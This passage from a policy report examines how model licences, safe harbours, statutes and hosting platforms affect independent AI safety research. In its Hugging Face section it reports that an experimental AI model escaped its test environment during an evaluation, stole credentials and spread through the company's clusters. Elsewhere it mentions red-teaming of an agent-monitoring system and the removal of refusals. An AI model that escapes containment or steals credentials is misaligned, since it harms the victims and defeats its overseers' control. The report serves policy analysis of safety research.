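The non-commercial licence for MiniMax's M2.7 leads to much the same result. It treats any paid service that relies on the model as commercial, so a paid audit of M2.7 would count. The firm could ask either developer for permission, but Mistral may grant or refuse it "in Mistral AI's sole discretion". The auditor would depend on the company whose product it is checking. A developer that expects a bad report can refuse, and a firm that hopes to audit the next model has a reason to soften its findings. This dependence is probably the most harmful effect of non-commercial terms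 on safety work, though neither licence seems designed to produce it.

Suppose a start-up that sells guard models uses a larger model to generate 50,000 answers, some harmful and some harmless, and trains a guard to tell them apart. Under the MIT licence, it can do this freely. Under Mistral's licence it can't, because the limits on commercial use also apply to outputs. Under Llama 4's licence, it may train the guard on the answers but must put "Llama" at the start of the product's name, and requesting some of the harmful answers could breach the use policy.

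The older Llama licences are less clear about guard models. Llama 2's ban on using outputs to improve other large language models does not seem to cover a small classifier, but Meta says in its FAQ that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict training "another AI model (LLM or otherwise)". On that reading, the start-up could not use Llama outputs to train a classifier of any size.

The start-up may use outputs from models under NVIDIA's Open Model License, but NVIDIA's Community Model License is stricter. Its 15 April 2025 version forbids using outputs to "develop or improve any other AI models" without written approval, which can be given by email (NVIDIA, 2025). The ban does not apply to "Derivative Models", which include models trained on the outputs to perform similarly to NVIDIA's. A guard model does a different job, so it does not qualify. The start-up would therefore need approval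 to train a guard model that makes the NVIDIA model safer, but not to train an imitation of it.

### Evidence of deterrence at hosted services

Most of the evidence that terms deter research comes from hosted services, where the developer can see a test and close the tester's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. One artist found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

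To avoid trouble, some of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to waited for others to go first and then copied their methods, and some shared findings only with close contacts. The researchers also described an incentive to study milder problems instead of dangerous ones. OpenAI had argued in court that the tests the New York Times ran on its model for a copyright suit amounted to hacking.

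This evidence has limits. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved. They were also arguing for a reform. But they spoke only to people who had done safety research despite the terms, not to anyone who had given up, so their evidence may understate the deterrent effect.

Their account dates from March 2024, and company policies have changed since then. That month, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for better protection, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report found that terms of service still often prohibited safety research. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, reports that rate limits, bot detection and terms of service restrict large-scale testing of these products through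 a browser, and that "no reliable permission pathway exists".

Midjourney withdrew one term that Longpre and colleagues saw as a deterrent to research on copyright, its threat to recover costs from users who infringed intellectual property. It removed the wording in March 2024, the month their paper appeared, but the timing is weak evidence that the paper prompted the change. According to TechCrunch's *Midjourney bets it can beat the copyright police* (2024), the change mainly replaced jokey language with more lawyerly clauses, and could be taken as a sign that the company expected AI developers to win their copyright cases.

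### Much thinner evidence for downloaded weights

The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues describe all happened at hosted services, and they found that this drew researchers to downloadable models. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, because people could test them on their own computers without risking suspension. Llama 2's terms allowed Meta to end a user's licence, but these researchers seem to have cared less about the restrictions than about being able to work unobserved.

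Complaints on the discussion page for MiniMax's M2.7 are weak evidence in the other direction. Several users objected in 2026 that the model's non-commercial licence was too vague to rely on. One, who liked the model, wrote that he might have to look for other options "just to be sure". But these users were worried about writing software with the model, not about testing its safety, and people who complain on such a page are not a representative sample.

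Henderson and Lemley argue that AI terms of use "chill good faith research", and give this as one reason many of the terms should be unenforceable. Their argument covers hosted and downloadable models together, and is plausible but largely untested for downloaded weights. People whose employers check licences, such as researchers at large companies or universities with cautious lawyers, are the most likely to hold back. A paid auditor has more to lose than an independent researcher, because clients may expect the firm to follow the terms. No comparable survey seems to have asked auditors or researchers whether a licence made them abandon a test.

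### Promises not to punish researchers

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and would waive any terms that forbid their tests. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake.

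In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. Someone who used the promise as cover for fraud would lose its protection, because a court or reviewer could later examine what they had done.

Longpre and colleagues are most concerned with who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this themselves. A company could therefore withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although the scope remained unclear.

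*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and others, proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The last proposal is especially useful for open weights, because a flaw in a base model may also exist in thousands of fine-tuned copies published by people the original developer doesn't know.

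*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues that safe harbours should cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, and points out that developers can offer most of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. Protection from suspension is mostly unnecessary for downloaded weights, since there is no account to suspend. Legal protection would be simple to add, because one sentence in the licence could exempt good-faith safety testing under stated rules from all of its restrictions. The Llama 4 policy and NVIDIA's 2025 licences contain no such sentence.

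### The Copyright Office and the EU Code

Researchers have also worried about section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption covering AI research, and the US Department of Justice also called for exemptions.

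The Copyright Office recommended against a section 1201 exemption for this research because it thought researchers did not need one. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office's position was that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid them, is not circumvention under section 1201. Henderson and Lemley agree, partly because people can bypass guardrails by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense. The argument is even stronger for open weights, since nobody has to break an access control to get files that anyone can download.

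The decision therefore helped researchers even though they lost. Its value is limited because a court could read the statute differently, and because neither the Office's view nor an exemption would block claims for breach of contract. The next three-year round is due to end in 2027.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). For models already on the market, another measure requires signatories to give suitable outside evaluators free access, which they may do by publishing the weights. Signatories must also not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules on matters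 such as user data and disclosure.

A signatory that enforced a guardrail clause against such an evaluator would probably break this promise. But the relevant chapter covers only the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. It also binds only signatories, and Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so the university in Munich cannot rely on it when testing Llama 4.

### Safety layers that outsiders cannot test

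Permission to test a safety component is of little use if the developer has not released it. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can examine the refusals trained into them, but not a filter that runs only on the developer's servers. When a hosted service does not answer a request, an outsider often cannot tell which component was responsible. Longpre and colleagues explain that a separate filter may have caught the request, the model may have refused, or the website may have cut off the answer.

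*Testing the Black Box* warns that testing through the API instead of the website may miss safety layers that exist only in the consumer product, as well as the effects of account memory and browsing context. An API test of a health chatbot may therefore measure a different system from the one patients use.

Model cards rarely fill this gap. Chae and colleagues found that their safety sections often rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures observed or the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. They conclude that these claims are difficult to reproduce. The paper's word counts are unreliable, but its criticism of missing test details does not depend on them.

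Even a detailed model card may describe tests that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous it could become, then kept the resulting versions private. The Apache licence allows anyone to run a similar experiment on the public weights. A more dangerous version would be strong evidence against OpenAI's conclusion, but a less dangerous one may only mean that the outsider did the fine-tuning badly. There are good reasons not to publish a model trained to help with biological attacks, but a trusted evaluator could examine it privately.

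*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny, and says that secure facilities can provide this access with limited risk. It also finds that developers have implemented less than is technically possible. Wider access is therefore held back partly by unwillingness and cost.

### The Hugging Face breach

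In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face showed that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders as well as researchers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an autonomous AI system got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. The system then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the attacker was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face learned this only when OpenAI published it, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

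The security team wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says that the team's first choice was an unnamed model from a leading American company.

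The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The team could switch to GLM-5.2 easily because Z.ai had released it under the MIT licence in June 2026, according to Forkast, which let them use it for any purpose without asking permission. Mistral's Research License would have ruled out the same work because it excludes employees' daily tasks, and analysing an attack on their company is one of them. Llama 4's policy forbids creating malicious code or helping to create it, but not studying it. A guardrail clause would have mattered only if the model had refused to help and the team had removed its refusals. Hugging Face mentions no such change to GLM-5.2.

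Hugging Face advises choosing and checking a capable model before an attack, so that it is ready to run locally. Few organisations have the hardware and staff to do this as easily as Hugging Face. The company does not present the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It is hardly neutral about open models, since it hosts them, but the refusals it describes are a predictable result of filters that judge a request by its content alone.

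OpenMined blames the provider's inability to verify who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own servers, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops technology for this kind of verification, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis is sound. Verified access would let defenders work while keeping most of the protection against attackers, as long as the provider could check claims quickly enough in an emergency. Both defenders and attackers can use an open-weight model under the MIT license without this check.

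### Access by private contract

Developers can also sign a private contract that gives selected independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents, much like the access employees have. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. It can cover safety layers and unreleased models that a licence on published weights could not.

The first attempts were small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave a substantial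 part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both developers have since promised more, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, because he regards them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

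Evaluators inside a company are likely to see valuable secrets, sometimes by accident, so a developer will want some control over what they disclose. It can supervise the evaluators and limit what they take off site. A right to redact their published report is riskier, because the developer could use it to hide unfavorable findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers be allowed to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The second rule would at least let readers know when a report was missing something important. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious concerns to the board.

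Private contracts do little for universities, audit firms or start-ups, because the developer chooses whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues found the same problem with earlier research programmes, where researchers believed that knowing someone at the company helped them get in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that trustworthy assessments benefit from a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", but an embedded evaluator has to work under a contract with the developer. A researcher who downloads a model under the MIT licence needs no invitation and can publish without showing the developer a draft, but can study only what the developer has released.

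## Standard licences, statutes and hosting platforms as alternatives

A developer that wants to publish weights and still limit harm can use a standard licence instead of writing its own. It can choose a permissive licence and leave harmful uses to the law, or choose a licence that forbids them. Legislators can also restrict those uses directly, and hosting platforms can decide which weights to offer and to whom.

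| Approach | What restrains harmful use | Does it need a right in the weights or the user's agreement? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence for models | General law and any safeguards in the release | No | Regulators, prosecutors and victims |
| Standard licence with safety terms | A list of forbidden uses | Yes | The developer |
| Statute | A law aimed at the use | No | Regulators, prosecutors and victims |
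| Hosting site | The site's control over its own servers | No | The site |

### One permissive licence for a whole release

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, published the OpenMDW licence in 2025. In *For Approval*, the foundation's request for official recognition of the licence, Dolan (2026) reports that academic researchers had found it hard to work out which licence text applied to which part of a model release. OpenMDW uses one short text for all the "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, with their architecture and weights, and any related data, documentation and software that the developer provides under the agreement.

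The grant uses the MIT licence's permission to "deal in" the materials "without restriction". It also names copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, but covers only those "included or embodied" in the materials. The patent grant may therefore have the same gap as Apache 2.0's when a developer releases a guard model alone. The database right matters mainly for European developers, and the trade-secret grant adds little once the weights are public.

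A permissive licence works whether or not anyone owns the weights, because users have permission if copyright protects the weights and don't need it if nothing does. But if no one holds a right in the weights, a licence that forbids some uses binds only the people who agreed to it.

The licence places few duties on users. Anyone who redistributes the materials must include the licence and keep the copyright and origin notices. Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence does not require them to mark their changes. They also don't have to pass on the safety warnings in the model card. The licence puts no limits on outputs, so a start-up could train a guard model on them. It would also allow an auditor to switch off a safeguard and charge for the test.

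The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* points out that a licence can cover a whole release without obliging the developer to publish all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW 1.1 on 28 May 2026 and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron models. NVIDIA's overview lists Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW 1.1, but Isaac GR00T under the NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0.

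At the end of August, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counted 48 OpenMDW release groups from 12 publishers. The post appeared on the licence's own website, so the project was counting its own adopters, but its rules were fairly strict. It left out mirrors and third-party compressed copies, and counted a release only if it could tie the weights to the licence. With 48 groups, OpenMDW is still rare, and its spread depends heavily on NVIDIA, which accounts for 30 of them.

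### Suing over a model one uses

Version 1.0 ended the licence of anyone who sued over patents in the materials. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits, with an exception for people who were sued first. The clause applies whoever the defendant is, as does a similar one in NVIDIA's own licence.

The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026. The Initiative had not yet decided two weeks later, when *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW AI License to Open Source Initiative* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) covered the request. Approval would apply only to the licence. According to its minutes, the Initiative's board treats approval as separate from whether a particular system meets the AI definition.

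Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, opposed the copyright clause during the review. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but copyright infringement requires copying, which is a deliberate act. Suppose a programmer publishes code under the MIT licence and a model developer includes it in a release without her copyright notice. If she sues, she loses her licence to the model, although she did nothing wrong.

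Dolan replied that she could still seek damages and an order to stop distribution, and would lose only her permission to use the model she was calling unlawful. He doubted she would want that permission. He compared her position to that of SCO, a software company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while continuing to distribute it. He also found an older approved licence that ends after any intellectual property suit against a contributor.

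Dolan is right that the clause gives the developer no immunity. His claim that a wronged programmer loses nothing she wants is less convincing. Her employer may have built a product on the model before she discovered the copying, and replacing the model could cost more than she would recover by suing.

Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, also objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. If a court read this as a duty, a developer could end almost any user's licence, since no user can clear the rights in undisclosed training data. Dolan answered that the paragraph only allocates risk. His reading is more natural, because the paragraph sits among the disclaimers. Chestek proposed changing a few words, which seems worth doing for a licence meant for thousands of models.

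The obvious safety objection to OpenMDW is that it gives a fraudster the same permission as a hospital. Its supporters can answer that a licence term was unlikely to stop the fraudster anyway, and that the hospital's auditor benefits from having no use restrictions to check. The developer does give up influence over companies that obey licences, such as the Burlington electricity company that Meta's policy bars from running its grid on Llama 4.

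### Apache 2.0 rewritten to forbid harmful uses

Chae and colleagues want to keep that influence. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the forbidden uses in the same file:

- The text refers to a "Model" and its "Output" instead of a "Work", and licenses the developer's "intellectual property or other rights" instead of only copyright.
- The model card replaces the notice file. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version must say in its card that they changed the model, and must pass on the attribution notices from the original card.
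- Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and then distributes it, must put the original's name at the start of the new name.
- A new section 10 requires users to follow an attached acceptable use policy, and lets the developer end the licence at once for a material breach.
- A new section 11 excludes rights in the training data and in prompts.

This would solve the problem with Qwen's usage policy, which is on a website that the Apache licence doesn't mention. Recipients would get the list of forbidden uses with the licence, and the developer could not change the list after a recipient had downloaded the model.

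Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's Llama 4 policy as the list itself, which they consider well aligned with industry standards. The list therefore includes Meta's bans on using the model to run critical infrastructure and on removing safety measures. The second ban has no exception for research. They assure researchers that clear rules would provide "explicit boundaries and safe harbors", but their draft contains no safe harbour.

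Section 11 is a more serious flaw because it makes users cover the developer's legal fees, and any claims that result, if they use the model where local law may restrict it because of the model's data. If the Munich court is right about songs in weights, a small German company that used a music model under this licence could have to pay for the developer's defence. Under OpenMDW, users bear their own risk but do not have to indemnify the developer.

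The draft also does little to secure the user's agreement, although Chae and colleagues themselves explain that a use policy depends on it. Under OpenMDW, anyone who exercises the rights it grants accepts its terms. The draft has no equivalent clause and needs one much more than OpenMDW does, since a court that finds no copyright in the weights would look for a contract.

The best reason to standardise such terms, given in a 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues, is that small differences between them confuse users. A company that combines three models may have to compare three lists of restrictions to find out whether it can build a tool for triaging patients. McDuff and colleagues interviewed people who used licences with behavioural clauses, which forbid certain conduct, and compared the wording of existing ones. Roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by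 the end of 2023. The paper proposed a shared set of clauses, which could be extended for fields such as medicine, and software to help developers assemble them.

Standard wording makes a rule clearer but does not settle who should write it. Chae and colleagues cite Kevin Klyman, who argues that developers define these restrictions unilaterally. He considers the restrictions defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society strongly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on fraud easily passes that test, but a ban on helping to run a power grid seems to fail it. A standard licence would also concentrate the legal risk, because a ruling against one clause would weaken that clause in every release that used it.

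Critics doubt that developers could enforce such a licence, but Chae and colleagues reply that enforcement need not depend on lawsuits. Download pages could require people to acknowledge the rules, users could report violations, and hosting sites could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. This is a sensible answer, but a site can also take all of these measures for a model under the MIT licence.

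### Laws against the use itself

Henderson and Lemley think that legislation, "not private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Legislation avoids some weaknesses of private terms. A statute binds someone who found the weights on a third-party page and never saw a licence. It applies whether or not anyone owns the weights, it can give victims their own legal claim, and legislators can include exceptions for research.

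The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A prosecutor does not have to show which model produced the image or what its licence allowed.

Policymakers have sometimes relied on licences instead. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. The agency's later report mentioned the option of having the government review and approve model licences before developers publish weights. Henderson and Lemley warn against taking such terms at face value before courts have tested them. Official approval would not make an unenforceable term enforceable, but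 the public might assume that somebody was enforcing it.

Henderson and Lemley concede that their approach leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse. That loss is small so far, since they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms. A harder problem is that even when misuse is already illegal, as fraud is, the police still have to find the offender, though they can get search warrants and bank records that a developer cannot. Statutes are also slow, apply only within their own jurisdictions and can be badly drafted, and a bad statute affects every model rather than only those released under a particular licence.

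### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act gives some developers a reason to drop restrictions from their licences. Article 53 imposes four main duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

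A developer that releases a model under a "free and open-source licence" does not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare the information for other companies. If the developer is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often supply that information.

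The European Commission explained in guidelines of July 2025 which licences qualify. Users must be able to access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or other non-commercial use;
- prohibits distribution of the model or its components;
- restricts use once a user passes a certain scale;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

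The guidelines allow narrow terms that restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and objective. The Open Source Initiative allows no such terms. A licence that bans only the design of biological weapons could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the Initiative's definition. The licence that Chae and colleagues propose is harder to classify because some of Meta's bans cover much more than serious dangers.

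Kimi K3's licence, for example, very likely fails the test. Moonshot lets people download the model for free, modify it and share it, including for commercial purposes. Very large products must display the model's name, but that is a form of attribution and probably doesn't count against the licence. The problem is the revenue clause, which makes large hosts sign a separate commercial licence based on their business and size.

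The result would be the same for every user because the exemption depends on the licence's text, not on who downloads the model. Moonshot would have to prepare both kinds of documentation even though small hosts need no agreement. It could remove this obstacle by dropping the revenue clause, but a share of a large host's income is probably worth far more than the paperwork would cost.

K3 might lose the exemption anyway, because the Act withholds it from models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. A much larger model that used 50 billion of its parameters on each of 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2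 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The exclusion exists because publishing a model makes some paperwork redundant but does not make the model safe. Anyone can inspect an open model's architecture, so the Act requires less documentation. But if the model can help someone attack a hospital's network, publishing it lets more people use it that way. Providers of models with systemic risk must therefore test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whatever licence they choose.

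Few other laws cover developers of open models so directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is ten times higher, and Chae and colleagues think most open-weight models fall outside the Act.

### Export controls

Export controls can do little about weights that a developer has already published, and US export rules generally exempt published information and software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can restrict chips and unreleased weights, and have tried to restrict access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign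 person access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded. According to Mozilla, the US government also considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Gates, removals and labels on hosting sites

A hosting site can require visitors to identify themselves, take a model down, or attach a warning. Because it controls its own servers, it can do this without proving who owns the model. These measures can reach many users on Hugging Face, where so many people get their models.

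On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a model so that visitors must share their contact details, and sometimes answer questions, to get access. The developer can approve requests automatically or one by one. Meta's gate for Llama 4 records who accepted the licence, but an approved visitor can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. Gates are most useful for models that few people already have, such as a version without safeguards that a developer wants to share only with vetted researchers.

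In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to the language model GPT-4chan without anyone having to interpret a licence or go to court. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained the model on posts from a message board notorious for racism. The company first let him keep it on the site as long as its model card carried clear warnings, and disabled the feature for trying it in a browser. The company then blocked downloads.

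Removing a model from one site is less effective when another site will host it. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from a payment processor. Many people had used such models to make sexual images without consent. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find for people who didn't know where to look, which may have stopped some casual users. A rule shared by several large sites would have been more effective.

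Labels interfere least with users, but they are only as reliable as the information behind them. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of a model's page, but the site relies largely on uploaders to apply it. Even a simple licence label can be wrong. For example, cross found that the metadata for OpenSeek-Small-v1, a language model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, had at times listed a different licence from the one in its licence file. Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards cryptographically and having sites copy information about a model's origins to the pages of its fine-tuned versions. A signature would show that nobody had altered the card since the developer signed it, but not that its safety claims were true.

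The main objection to relying on hosting sites is that they are private companies with wide discretion. Hugging Face's terms let it remove any content it chooses, and a cautious company might delete every model that someone has trained to stop refusing requests, including those that researchers use to study how safeguards fail. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Preferring gated access to deletion would also help, because researchers could still apply to use a model and repeat earlier experiments on it.
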